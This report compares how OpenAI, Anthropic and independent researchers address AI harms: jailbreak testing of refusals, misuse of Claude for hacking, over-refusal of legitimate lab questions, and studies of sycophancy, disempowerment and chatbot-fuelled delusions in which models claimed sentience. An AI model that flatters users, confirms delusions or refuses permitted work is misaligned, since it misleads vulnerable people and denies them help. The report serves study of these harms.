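In refusal training, companies give a model many harmful requests and reward it for refusing them. OpenAI tests the trained models with jailbreak prompts. Astra refused 91.5% of the prompts about hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

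This comparison probably makes Astra look better than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that AI attackers had generated the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were expected to do badly. OpenAI took the useful precaution of drawing half the prompts from an attacker that had not supplied any of Astra's training data. Astra was tested without the classifiers that protect the product, and it still failed to refuse about one hostile prompt in twelve, which is a good reason for having other safeguards.

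Refusals can also obstruct legitimate research. In another OpenAI test, scientists with doctorates wrote questions about laboratory procedures that had gone wrong. Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals. If the adjusted score leaves out the questions Astra refused, as the outside evaluator SecureBio's scores do, Astra answered about 76% of the questions (48.4 / 63.5) and refused the rest. OpenAI may have wanted some of these refusals, since the questions covered fields such as virology, but a scientist trying to fix a failed experiment would notice them.

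Better training can reduce needless refusals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. That result covers a broad range of requests, so Astra could still be too cautious in biology.

A classifier may check the text of a request or answer, or look for signs of abuse in the model's internal activity. The developer can update it quickly after discovering a new kind of attack, which makes it a practical safeguard for a company that runs its own model.

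OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including work that appears unrelated to cybersecurity, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also noted. *Path to Astra* does not report how often these mistakes happen or what share of attacks the classifiers stop. The mistakes probably affect security professionals most, because they look for the same flaws as attackers do.

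Anthropic's September 2026 threat report offers some indirect evidence that safeguards on its stronger models work. It describes many hacking operations that used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, but Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, whose safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do such work. However, attackers may have had less access to those models, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

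### Counting the remedies for hacking

Anthropic's most detailed report on hacking, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, covers 832 banned accounts. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the user seemed to be, how much Claude had contributed, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase.

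Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack, and 69% used Claude to help develop tools such as malware. Only 54 users had it help them move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, but their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. A user's technical skill only weakly predicted the rest of their score. In the most serious case, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers had built a system that let Claude carry out many stages of the attack by itself.

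Guru and colleagues write that such findings shape "how we build Claude", but their examples are classifiers and other detectors. The table compares their remedies with those in *Path to Astra*, again leaving out testing and monitoring. The second column covers only OpenAI's measures against misuse, not those against a model that acts harmfully on its own.

| Place of remedy | Guru and colleagues | OpenAI, *Path to Astra* |
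|---|---|---|
| The model | 0 | 2 (done) |
| Safeguards around the model | 2 (done) | 1 (done) |
| Accounts | 3 (2 done, 1 done and asked) | 2 (done) |
| Provenance and disclosure | 0 | 0 |
| Users and the public | 0 | 0 |
| Law and other institutions | 4 (asked) | 0 |
| Narrow count | 0 | 2 |
| Wide count | 2 | 3 |

Anthropic uses two safeguards, improved classifiers and a system that blocks requests for things like ransomware as they arrive. The company also bans accounts, checks the identity of security professionals who need riskier help, and shares what it learns about attackers, which it wants others to do more. It asks institutions for new categories in the ATT&CK catalogue, more use of AI by defenders, faster repair of software flaws, and less tolerance of insecure code.

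OpenAI's two model changes are general refusal training and stricter refusals for risky accounts. The companies may differ, but their documents also have different purposes. Anthropic's investigators described attackers they had caught, while OpenAI explained why it considered a new model safe enough to release.

Neither document contains recommendations for ordinary users. That makes sense, because people usually can't prevent a break-in at their hospital or bank.

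### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that developers and policymakers expect too much from changes to models. AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, their 2024 essay, puts the main defences against misuse outside the model. Their argument has four premises:

- Whether a use of AI is harmful usually depends on its context.
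- The model often cannot see that context.
- A model that tried to prevent every harmful use would therefore have to refuse many harmless ones.
- Better defences exist at the places where attackers use the output.

Phishing, which Hoffmann also used as a hard case, is their clearest example. Only the page behind the link is malicious, and the model that writes the email has no access to it. A spam filter can check the link, so it has a better chance than the model of stopping the attack.

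They acknowledge exceptions, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They also listed intimate images made without consent at first, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person pictured has agreed. They still think it reasonable for developers to block all nudity, because honest users would lose much less than if a model refused to write emails.

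The premise about context holds up fairly well for hacking. A company's own security team and a criminal may ask for the same thing, and the model cannot learn from refusal training which of them has permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both deal with this by checking who the user is. Narayanan and Kapoor had themselves argued that it is easier to judge an account with hundreds of requests than each request alone.

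But models now get more context than they did in 2024. In Anthropic's study, 80% of the banned users misused Claude Code, a tool that can run commands as well as write them. A model copying someone's files has far more information about what is going on than one that has only written an email. It may still be unable to tell whether the owner agreed to a security test, so the premise is weaker but not false.

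Narayanan and Kapoor argued that information about pathogens is already on the internet and that the laboratory work is the hard part. They wrote that a developer would have to make a model refuse all bioengineering to be sure it couldn't help with a weapon. Later evidence is less favourable to their argument. On the test of failed experiments, which used procedures that were not available online, Astra scored 48.4%, above the human experts' 80th percentile of 36.4%. Answering written questions is easier than doing the laboratory work, but the model can clearly help with more than what people can look up.

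Their conclusion also assumes that the developer wants to be sure of preventing an attack. A developer that only wants to make an attack less likely can accept a model that refuses only some dangerous requests and also refuses some harmless ones. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that removing a narrow body of knowledge from a model may have little effect on its other abilities, but it doesn't show how much ordinary biology a much larger model would lose.

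Moonshot's result fits their argument better. Removing material about attacks left most of the hacking ability intact, presumably because hacking is so close to ordinary programming. A developer could remove more, but at some point its model would become worse at programming.

The premise about outside defences is strongest for phishing, where email filters have had decades to improve, and weaker for sophisticated hacking. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. Anthropic concludes that AI can shift the burden of an attack back onto defenders, who could previously slow such groups down by learning to recognise their tools. Defences outside the model are still necessary because attackers can use other models, but those defences may not be enough.

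*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, argues more moderately that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where it is used, and that blanket statements in favour of either are unhelpful. The evidence from biology and hacking supports this, since filtering looks promising for specialised knowledge, while preventing hacking depends more on knowing who is asking and on repairing the software under attack.

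Narayanan and Kapoor point out that defences outside the model place a heavy burden on the rest of society, and they think developers have a moral duty to share it because they profit from the beneficial uses. They would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They also want outside groups to lead the search for dangerous capabilities, because a company that finds one it cannot fix would have to admit it was knowingly releasing a model people could use to attack others.

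## Anthropic's study of users who cede their judgement to Claude

When a woman asks Claude whether her boyfriend is manipulative, Claude has only her side of the story. If it confidently says yes, she may leave him because of a guess. She is not misusing Claude, and she is also the person its answer may harm, so there is no culprit like those in most company misuse studies.

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, studies conversations in which users cede their judgement to Claude. Sharma and colleagues excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent, whereas Google's 2024 study included only cases in which someone acted deliberately. Harm in the remaining conversations can come from the user's readiness to rely on Claude, from the way Claude answers, or from both. Anthropic has emphasised different causes at different times.

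### What the study measured

Sharma and colleagues consider people disempowered to the extent that they hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not truly their own, or act against their values. Losing a skill does not by itself count as disempowerment, as when someone who has GPS can no longer navigate by the stars.

A transcript rarely shows what people truly value or what they did afterwards, so the team measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to such harm. A severe rating therefore does not mean that somebody was harmed. The team compares this potential to that of seeing a doctor, who controls access to medicines and knows more than the patient. Those advantages could lead to disempowerment, but whether they do depends on how the doctor behaves.

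The sample was about 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each form of disempowerment potential. The table's rates of severe potential come from Anthropic's post about the study, and its descriptions are based on the paper's rating guide.

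| Form | What makes a case severe | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion, such as a government plot, or supplies invented information | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | About 1 in 6,000 |

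Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 in the sample, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them. In 0.018%, or about 270, users seemed to have taken actions that went against their own values. The researchers think the true numbers are probably higher, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

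These rates are rough. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but that test is lenient, because on a four-level scale a rater who called every conversation "mild" would fail it only on the severe ones. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating the results as precise estimates. They looked at each conversation in isolation and studied only Claude, and they expect rates to differ for other chatbots. Outsiders would find the results hard to check, since Anthropic gave researchers only aggregated outputs even in a pilot programme for independent research.

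### Users liked these conversations

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average.

Users gave below-average ratings when they seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own. This is not very surprising, because regret was one of the main signs the researchers looked for. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings, which suggests they hadn't noticed anything wrong.

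Users who rate conversations may not be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer. Still, a company that trains its model to earn good ratings could be training it to give answers like these.

### How training can produce flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One source is the way developers turn a text-predicting model into an assistant. People are shown pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will like, then train the assistant to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to choose flattering answers, the assistant can learn to flatter. Most preference data also records what people like immediately rather than what they would be glad of a month later.

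Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models, which the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, would discourage disempowering answers. They used 360 artificial prompts, chosen for how well they provoked such answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each prompt 32 times, and Opus 4.5 judged which answers were disempowering. For example, simply giving a moral verdict to a user who asked for one counted as disempowering, but helping her work out her own values did not.

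The researchers then used best-of-N sampling. They drew N answers to a prompt, kept the one the preference model scored highest, and recorded how often that answer was disempowering. A larger N gives the preference model more answers to choose from, so any bias in its scores has more effect.

Suppose a share p of the possible answers to a prompt are disempowering, and a preference model selects the highest-scoring of N sampled answers. If the model always scored disempowering answers below the others, it would select one only when all N were disempowering, which has probability pᴺ. If it always scored them above the others, the probability of selecting one would be 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If its scores were unrelated to disempowerment, the probability would be p. With p = 0.5 and N = 8, these probabilities are about 0.4%, 99.6% and 50%.

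Anthropic's preference model behaved most like the third case. Choosing the answers it scored highest changed the rate of disempowering answers little. The model therefore did not favor such answers, as users apparently did, but it did not reliably discourage them either. Sharma and colleagues conclude that standard training of this kind may not be enough, and they suggest preference models that explicitly reward empowerment.

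The experiment's prompts don't represent ordinary use, and its grader was inconsistent, sometimes grading identical advice differently because one answer added a phrase such as "but you know best". Developers also train assistants in other ways, including on material based on written principles. But the result matters for responsibility because Anthropic decides what a preference model rewards, and users have no say in it.

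### What changed between the paper and the post

Anthropic's post does not mention this experiment. In its best-known passage, Anthropic writes that users "are not being passively manipulated" but ask questions such as "what should I do?" and usually accept the answers. The post attributes disempowerment to "people voluntarily ceding" their agency and to "Claude obliging rather than redirecting".

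The two texts also discuss different possible explanations for the rise in disempowerment potential between late 2024 and late 2025, though both say the cause is unknown. The paper notes that the rise coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 but was too gradual for the releases to explain it fully. The post doesn't mention the releases and discusses changes in who uses Claude, how they use it and what they rate.

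In their conclusion, Sharma and colleagues propose training the model on users' long-term outcomes instead of their immediate satisfaction, and on artificial examples written for the purpose. They also suggest that assistants could check in with users periodically and remember what each user values. These count as safeguards because a product could do both without retraining the model. Finally, they want to make people more aware of the drawbacks of AI assistants. The paper therefore offers two changes to the model, or four measures if the safeguards are included, though these are ideas for research, not commitments.

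Anthropic's post proposes one change to the model, reducing sycophancy, which it calls "necessary but not sufficient". It reports that sycophancy has been declining across generations of Claude. The post acknowledges that existing safeguards mostly look at single exchanges and can miss patterns that build up over time, so it proposes safeguards that follow a user for longer. It also proposes user education, because changes to the model "are unlikely to fully address the problem".

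Anthropic's post differs less from its paper than Google's 2024 blog post does from its own, which dropped both model changes. Anthropic's post kept one but mainly explained why it would not be enough, and did not mention that the company's own training signal had failed to discourage the behaviour.

### Changing Claude's training

Three months later, Anthropic reported on a model change of this kind in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The study drew on a million conversations from March and April, of which about 38,000 were requests for personal guidance after repeat users were removed. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

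Pressure from users seemed to make Claude more sycophantic. It was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which people pushed back and in 9% of those in which they did not. People pushed back most often in conversations about relationships, 21% of the time. Some, for example, criticised Claude's first assessment or supplied a lot of one-sided detail.

Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial scenarios about relationships for training. Claude produced two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded how well the answers followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave. This closely resembles the January paper's suggestion of training on artificial examples, though it does not appear to be a direct result of that study, which the April post does not mention.

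Anthropic tested the new models by giving them the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. This is a demanding test because a model tends to stay consistent with earlier responses that appear to be its own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. It also improved on other topics, although the new scenarios covered only relationships.

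Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement, because much else had changed between the two models. Another Claude model did the grading, which is a further reason for caution. Still, the behaviour halved from one version to the next, which shows that it can change a lot while users' requests stay the same. The post does not propose user education.

### Experiments with flattering advice

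Anthropic studies what people do when they choose to talk to Claude, so its studies can't easily separate the effect of the model from the effect of the person. An experiment can do this by randomly assigning people to different models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon did so in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They declared no competing interests.

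They first measured how often 11 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, endorsed what a user had done. On average the models did so 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided the poster was wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

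Three preregistered experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" afterwards and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects in the imagined disputes were larger.

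Participants also trusted the sycophantic replies more, rated them as better, and were 13% more likely to say they would return. That agrees with the thumbs-up ratings in Anthropic's data, but here the replies were assigned at random, so the difference can't be explained by the type of person who seeks flattery.

The main weakness of the experiments is that they compared flattering replies only with disapproving ones. They had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. The researchers also measured people's intentions immediately after the replies, not whether they later apologised.

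Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI instead of a person, but it influenced their judgement just as much. A neutral, machine-like tone did not reduce this influence either. These results suggest that disclosing that a reply comes from an AI, or making a chatbot sound less like a friend, is not enough to protect users' judgement.

Cheng and colleagues don't expect the market to solve the problem, because sycophancy brings users back. They ask developers to train for long-term social outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction, and want regulators to treat sycophancy as a distinct harm and perhaps require audits before release. For users, they suggest cues in the product and literacy programmes that explain the tendency to flatter. They present these as a complement to the other measures, as Anthropic's post does with user education.

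### Chat logs from people who became deluded

The most serious version of the problem is a chatbot that encourages a delusion. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. Most of the conversations were with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The study is independent as this report uses the term, although OpenAI supported it with a gift, and both OpenAI and Google provided free use of their models.

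The researchers had a Google model label each message and checked a sample by hand. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. The chatbots often rephrased the user's idea, called it unique and gave it grand significance. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in all but one case the chatbot claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in one of the next three messages.

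The study has no comparison group of users who talked to the same models without harm. GPT-4o might have flattered those users just as much, so the logs don't show that sycophancy caused these delusions.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a later analysis of these conversations, compared two statistical models of how delusional messages follow one another. The first allowed the user to influence the chatbot but not the reverse. The second allowed influence in both directions and fitted the data much better. The study covers only a few people who had already reported harm, but its result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the chatbot only follows the user.

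Moore and colleagues ask developers to share anonymised data on harmful and borderline cases. They also think general-purpose chatbots should not claim to be sentient or express romantic or platonic attachment to users. This restriction would rule out some harmless fiction, but one participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. Their industry and policy recommendations do not include any changes to users' behaviour.

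Standard tests may miss this kind of harm. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues that chatbots need testing on long conversations like those vulnerable people have, which general collections of chats do not capture.

### Who users think is responsible

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) treats flattery as one of several "dark patterns", a term from web design for deliberate tricks such as a hidden opt-out button. The paper extends the term to manipulative behaviour in conversation "whether intentional or emergent", so it doesn't have to prove that a developer meant to manipulate anyone. This avoids a difficulty with the word "misuse", which requires somebody's intention.

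Thirty-four people saw eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative and a neutral reply. Most noticed obvious manipulation, such as a chatbot that promoted particular products, but participants often mistook flattery and agreement for ordinary politeness. One participant called a reply that praised a user for stopping their medication "heart-warming", then felt deceived on seeing the more responsible reply.

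Opinions about responsibility varied with the scenario. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 participants blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. For excessive flattery, six blamed the user, and one explained that people "just blindly trust" the AI. Another participant, discussing political bias, objected that "the user can't really avoid it if they don't even realize it's happening". The sample was small and young, and people may judge real cases differently from hypothetical ones.

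Shi and colleagues think accountability should rest with companies and other human organisations. They ask developers to change the reward signal to penalise empty agreement and reward well-founded dissent, much as Sharma's team suggested. They also want companies to make chatbots less humanlike, label persuasive content and give users control over tone. They say users should learn to recognise manipulation and be careful how much they trust the answers.

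The table compares all six documents, leaving out testing, monitoring and data sharing as before.

| Place of remedy | Sharma and colleagues | Anthropic, January | Anthropic, April | Cheng and colleagues | Moore and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 2 (asked) | 1 (done, but insufficient) | 1 (done) | 1 (asked) | 0 | 1 (asked) |
| Safeguards around the model | 2 (asked) | 2 (1 asked, 1 insufficient) | 0 | 1 (insufficient) | 2 (1 asked, 1 insufficient) | 2 (asked) |
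| Accounts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Provenance and disclosure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (insufficient) | 0 | 2 (asked) |
| Users and the public | 1 (asked) | 1 (asked) | 0 | 2 (asked) | 0 | 1 (asked) |
| Law and other institutions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (asked) | 1 (asked) | 2 (asked) |
| Narrow count | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wide count | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Moore and colleagues don't specify whether training or a filter should stop chatbots from claiming sentience. Classifying this as training would raise their narrow count to one. Changes of tone count as safeguards because a developer can make them through default settings.

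On this harm, the independent authors differ from Anthropic's researchers mainly in wanting outside institutions to act, which Anthropic does not ask for in any of its three documents. The independent authors do not ask for more changes to the model than Anthropic's researchers do.

### Does "ceding" describe the data?

Part of the sentence in Anthropic's January post describes what users did. In the summaries that Sharma's team produced, users repeatedly asked for verdicts and scripts and rarely objected to what they got. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reported this as at least one piece of good news for the provider.

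However, the finding is partly built into the method. The rating guide defines severe distortion of value judgements and actions by the user handing things over to Claude, so the cases rated severe will show users delegating. For distorted beliefs, the most common severe form, the guide goes by what Claude does, and "ceding" fits less well. A user who suspects that strangers are following him and asks "am I crazy?" is seeking a second opinion rather than giving up his judgement, and in the worst cases Claude answered "CONFIRMED".

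The post's claim that Claude was not "pushing in a certain direction" is also doubtful. The paper's summaries of relationship advice include "you must leave" and "block them", which push users in a direction even though they had asked for advice.

Whether users cede their judgement voluntarily is a matter of interpretation. Sharma and colleagues write that adults sometimes "voluntarily enter authority-ceding relationships" to explain why deference is not always harmful, but they also warn about cases without informed consent. Someone who doesn't know that a chatbot tends to agree with her can hardly consent to the effects. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), an ethical framework for humanlike AI, similarly argues that satisfaction is not evidence of autonomy, because a person may be entirely satisfied with having outsourced her judgement. In the April study, Anthropic also found users with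 little choice, who had turned to Claude because they could not get or afford a professional.

The April figures on pushback suggest that some users did the opposite of ceding their judgement. When users defended their own view, Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic as when they didn't object. These users may have needed Claude to keep disagreeing with them more than they needed to learn to think for themselves.

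It would be fairer to say that users ask for judgements and Claude too often supplies them without enough doubt. Users can still do something about this, but the case for educating them is weaker than the post implies. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) matches a set of AI literacy lessons to the problems that Sharma's team identified. Its author admits that the lessons address what people do wrong with AI better than how they relate to it emotionally. Yet Sharma and colleagues found that signs of actual harm were most strongly associated with emotional attachment and with treating Claude as an authority. Lessons about sycophancy might do better, but none of these studies tested them on users.

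## Suicide risk and emotional dependence on ChatGPT

In 2025, OpenAI gave three different accounts of why people come to harm when they confide in ChatGPT. In March, its researchers and a team from the MIT Media Lab linked emotional dependence to both users and the model. In October, OpenAI announced that it had retrained ChatGPT to respond better to people in crisis. In November, its lawyers told a California court that a 16-year-old boy's own misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death, to the extent that the death had any cause.

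The third account is a legal defence, which has a different purpose from research. It also concerns suicide, while the March studies were about loneliness and dependence.

### Four weeks with three versions of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 981 American adults used ChatGPT for four weeks. Participants had to talk to it for at least five minutes a day and received $100 for finishing. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people, but well over half dropped out or didn't meet the study's conditions.

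The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three versions of ChatGPT: one that answered in text, one that spoke in a neutral, professional manner, and one that spoke in a warmer, more expressive manner. They also assigned each participant to discuss personal topics (such as what they were grateful for), impersonal topics, or whatever they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that disrupts someone's life.

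By the end of the trial, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. It had no group that went without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year might explain both changes.

Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those who used the warmer voice were the least dependent on it. They scored 0.11 points lower than text users on a five-point scale, and users of the neutral voice scored 0.07 points lower. Both advantages faded with heavy use. People who talked to the neutral voice for a long time each day socialised less and showed more problematic use than comparable text users.

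Heavier users did worse on all four measures. An increase of one standard deviation in daily use was associated with 0.10 points more dependence and, on a four-point scale, 0.03 points more loneliness. These differences are small, but an average can hide a few people who were badly affected.

How people felt at the start was by far the best predictor of how they felt at the end. Someone who began one point lonelier than another finished about 0.88 points lonelier. But this mostly shows that loneliness changes little in a month, not that lonely people are especially vulnerable to chatbots. Other traits are better evidence of vulnerability. For example, people who had used companion chatbots before, or who trusted ChatGPT more, ended up more dependent on it. Fang and colleagues treat these results as exploratory because they could not assign such traits at random.

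### Hours of use are partly a matter of design

Participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes, so heavy use may have made some of them lonelier, or lonely people may have talked more. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) found some support for both. People who socialised little at the start used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and those who used it more saw a larger drop in their contact with others (−0.217). The second correlation means that time spent accounts for under 5% (0.217 squared) of the variation in how people's social contact changed.

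OpenAI and MIT's joint summary for the public, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists duration of use among the "personal factors" that influence outcomes, together with emotional needs and perceptions of AI. Duration is only partly a personal factor, because the trial showed that the product also affects how long people use it. Users of the text version spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 5.56 minutes for users of the neutral voice and 6.16 for users of the warm voice, which is about 42% more than for text. The times for text are estimates, but the researchers assigned the versions at random, so users' personalities are unlikely to explain the gap.

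This matters for the finding that the warm voice did no extra harm. If a warm voice makes people lonelier by keeping them talking for longer, a comparison between people who talked for equally long will miss that harm. People with the warm voice and a free choice of topic were also the largest group among the heaviest tenth of users.

Everyone in the trial used the same model, GPT-4o, and the two voices differed only in the instructions OpenAI gave them. No version had training meant to reduce flattery or discourage dependence, so the trial can't show how much a differently trained model would have helped. Suicidal thoughts were also not among its four main outcomes.

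OpenAI also used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in more than 3 million real conversations. Phang and colleagues studied roughly 6,000 heavy users of voice in detail. Most rarely had emotional conversations, but for a few people these made up more than half of their conversations. Some users became more emotional with ChatGPT over time, but the researchers knew too little about them to tell whether the model or something in their lives was responsible. They add that it can be hard to tell whether a model pushes someone towards an emotional relationship or enables one the person already wanted.

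The same eleven people wrote both papers, four from OpenAI and seven from MIT, but only the MIT-led paper, by Fang and colleagues, proposes much action. Fang and colleagues suggest that chatbots should handle emotional subjects without encouraging dependence, and perhaps become more distant as someone's use increases. They doubt that technical solutions are enough, so they also want better AI policy, wider efforts to reduce loneliness, and AI literacy lessons that cover psychological effects. Phang and colleagues write mainly about methods and ask for better measurement.

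The joint summary puts more weight on users' choices, saying that ChatGPT "isn't designed to replace or mimic human relationships" but that people may choose to use it that way. Yet the trial included a voice that OpenAI had designed to be more emotionally engaging than ChatGPT's default.

### Retraining the default model

Seven months later, OpenAI took on much more of the responsibility. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, rating the model's answers or advising on the approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies about severe mental illness, self-harm and emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and used them in training.

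The new training teaches ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm a conversation and direct people to help. In one example, a user writes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. ChatGPT acknowledges his fear but tells him clearly that no aircraft can do this, then suggests people he could talk to. If a user prefers ChatGPT to real people, it should encourage her to spend time with them.

OpenAI also changed the product around the model by rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models, expanding access to crisis hotlines and adding reminders to take breaks. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) had announced the rerouting, along with parental controls, a week after the parents of Adam Raine, the boy in the November filing, sued the company. OpenAI wrote that the work was already under way, so the timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit prompted it.

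The table gives OpenAI's main figures. The clinicians compared the update with the older GPT-4o, while the other comparisons are with the previous version of GPT-5.

| Subject | Weekly users with possible signs | Fall in undesired replies in real use | Fall in undesired replies judged by clinicians | Automated test score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
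| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The suicide figure, about 0.15% of weekly users, covers people whose conversations contained explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share had not changed, about 1.35 million people a week would have had such conversations.

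The shares are uncertain, however, because rare events are hard to classify accurately. Suppose 700 people in every million show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. It would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 incorrectly. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially.

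OpenAI also reports the percentage fall in undesired replies in real use without the original rate, so it is hard to translate the improvement into a number of people. A 65% fall could be a drop from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. A reply counts as undesired if it departs from OpenAI's own guides.

The clinicians' ratings are a useful check, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians. They judged more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o, which means it still gave about half to three-fifths as many. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts often disagree about what ChatGPT should write. Two raters who each rejected half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time.

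Still, this is one of the clearest cases of an AI company responding to harm by changing its model. The remedy counts, which again leave out testing and monitoring, show how different the October post is from the March papers.

| Place of remedy | Fang and colleagues | Phang and colleagues | OpenAI, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0 | 0 | 3 (done) |
| Safeguards around the model | 2 (asked) | 0 | 3 (done) |
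| Accounts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Provenance and disclosure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Users and the public | 1 (asked) | 0 | 0 |
| Law and other institutions | 2 (asked) | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow count | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Wide count | 2 | 0 | 6 |

OpenAI's training on each of the three subjects counts as a separate model change. Counting all three as a single update would lower OpenAI's narrow count to one and its wide count to four. Fang and colleagues' suggestions about emotional distance count as safeguards, as do other changes of tone. The only comparable step in the joint summary was a more open description of how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which changes neither the model nor the product.

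### Tests by outsiders

In August 2025, researchers at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, published an independent test of three chatbots in the peer-reviewed journal *Psychiatric Services*. The US National Institute of Mental Health funded the work. Thirteen clinicians sorted 30 questions about suicide by how risky it would be to answer them. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude each question 100 times, producing 9,000 replies.

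Fortune (2025) reported that the chatbots generally avoided giving specific instructions in response to the most dangerous questions, but were inconsistent on less extreme questions whose answers could still harm someone. The researchers concluded that all three chatbots needed "further refinement" and hoped to set benchmarks for such replies. Developers could refine a chatbot through training or with a filter, so this recommendation supports the wide count more clearly than the narrow one.

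Refusing more often would not necessarily be an improvement, since a worried parent may ask about warning signs and a student may need statistics.

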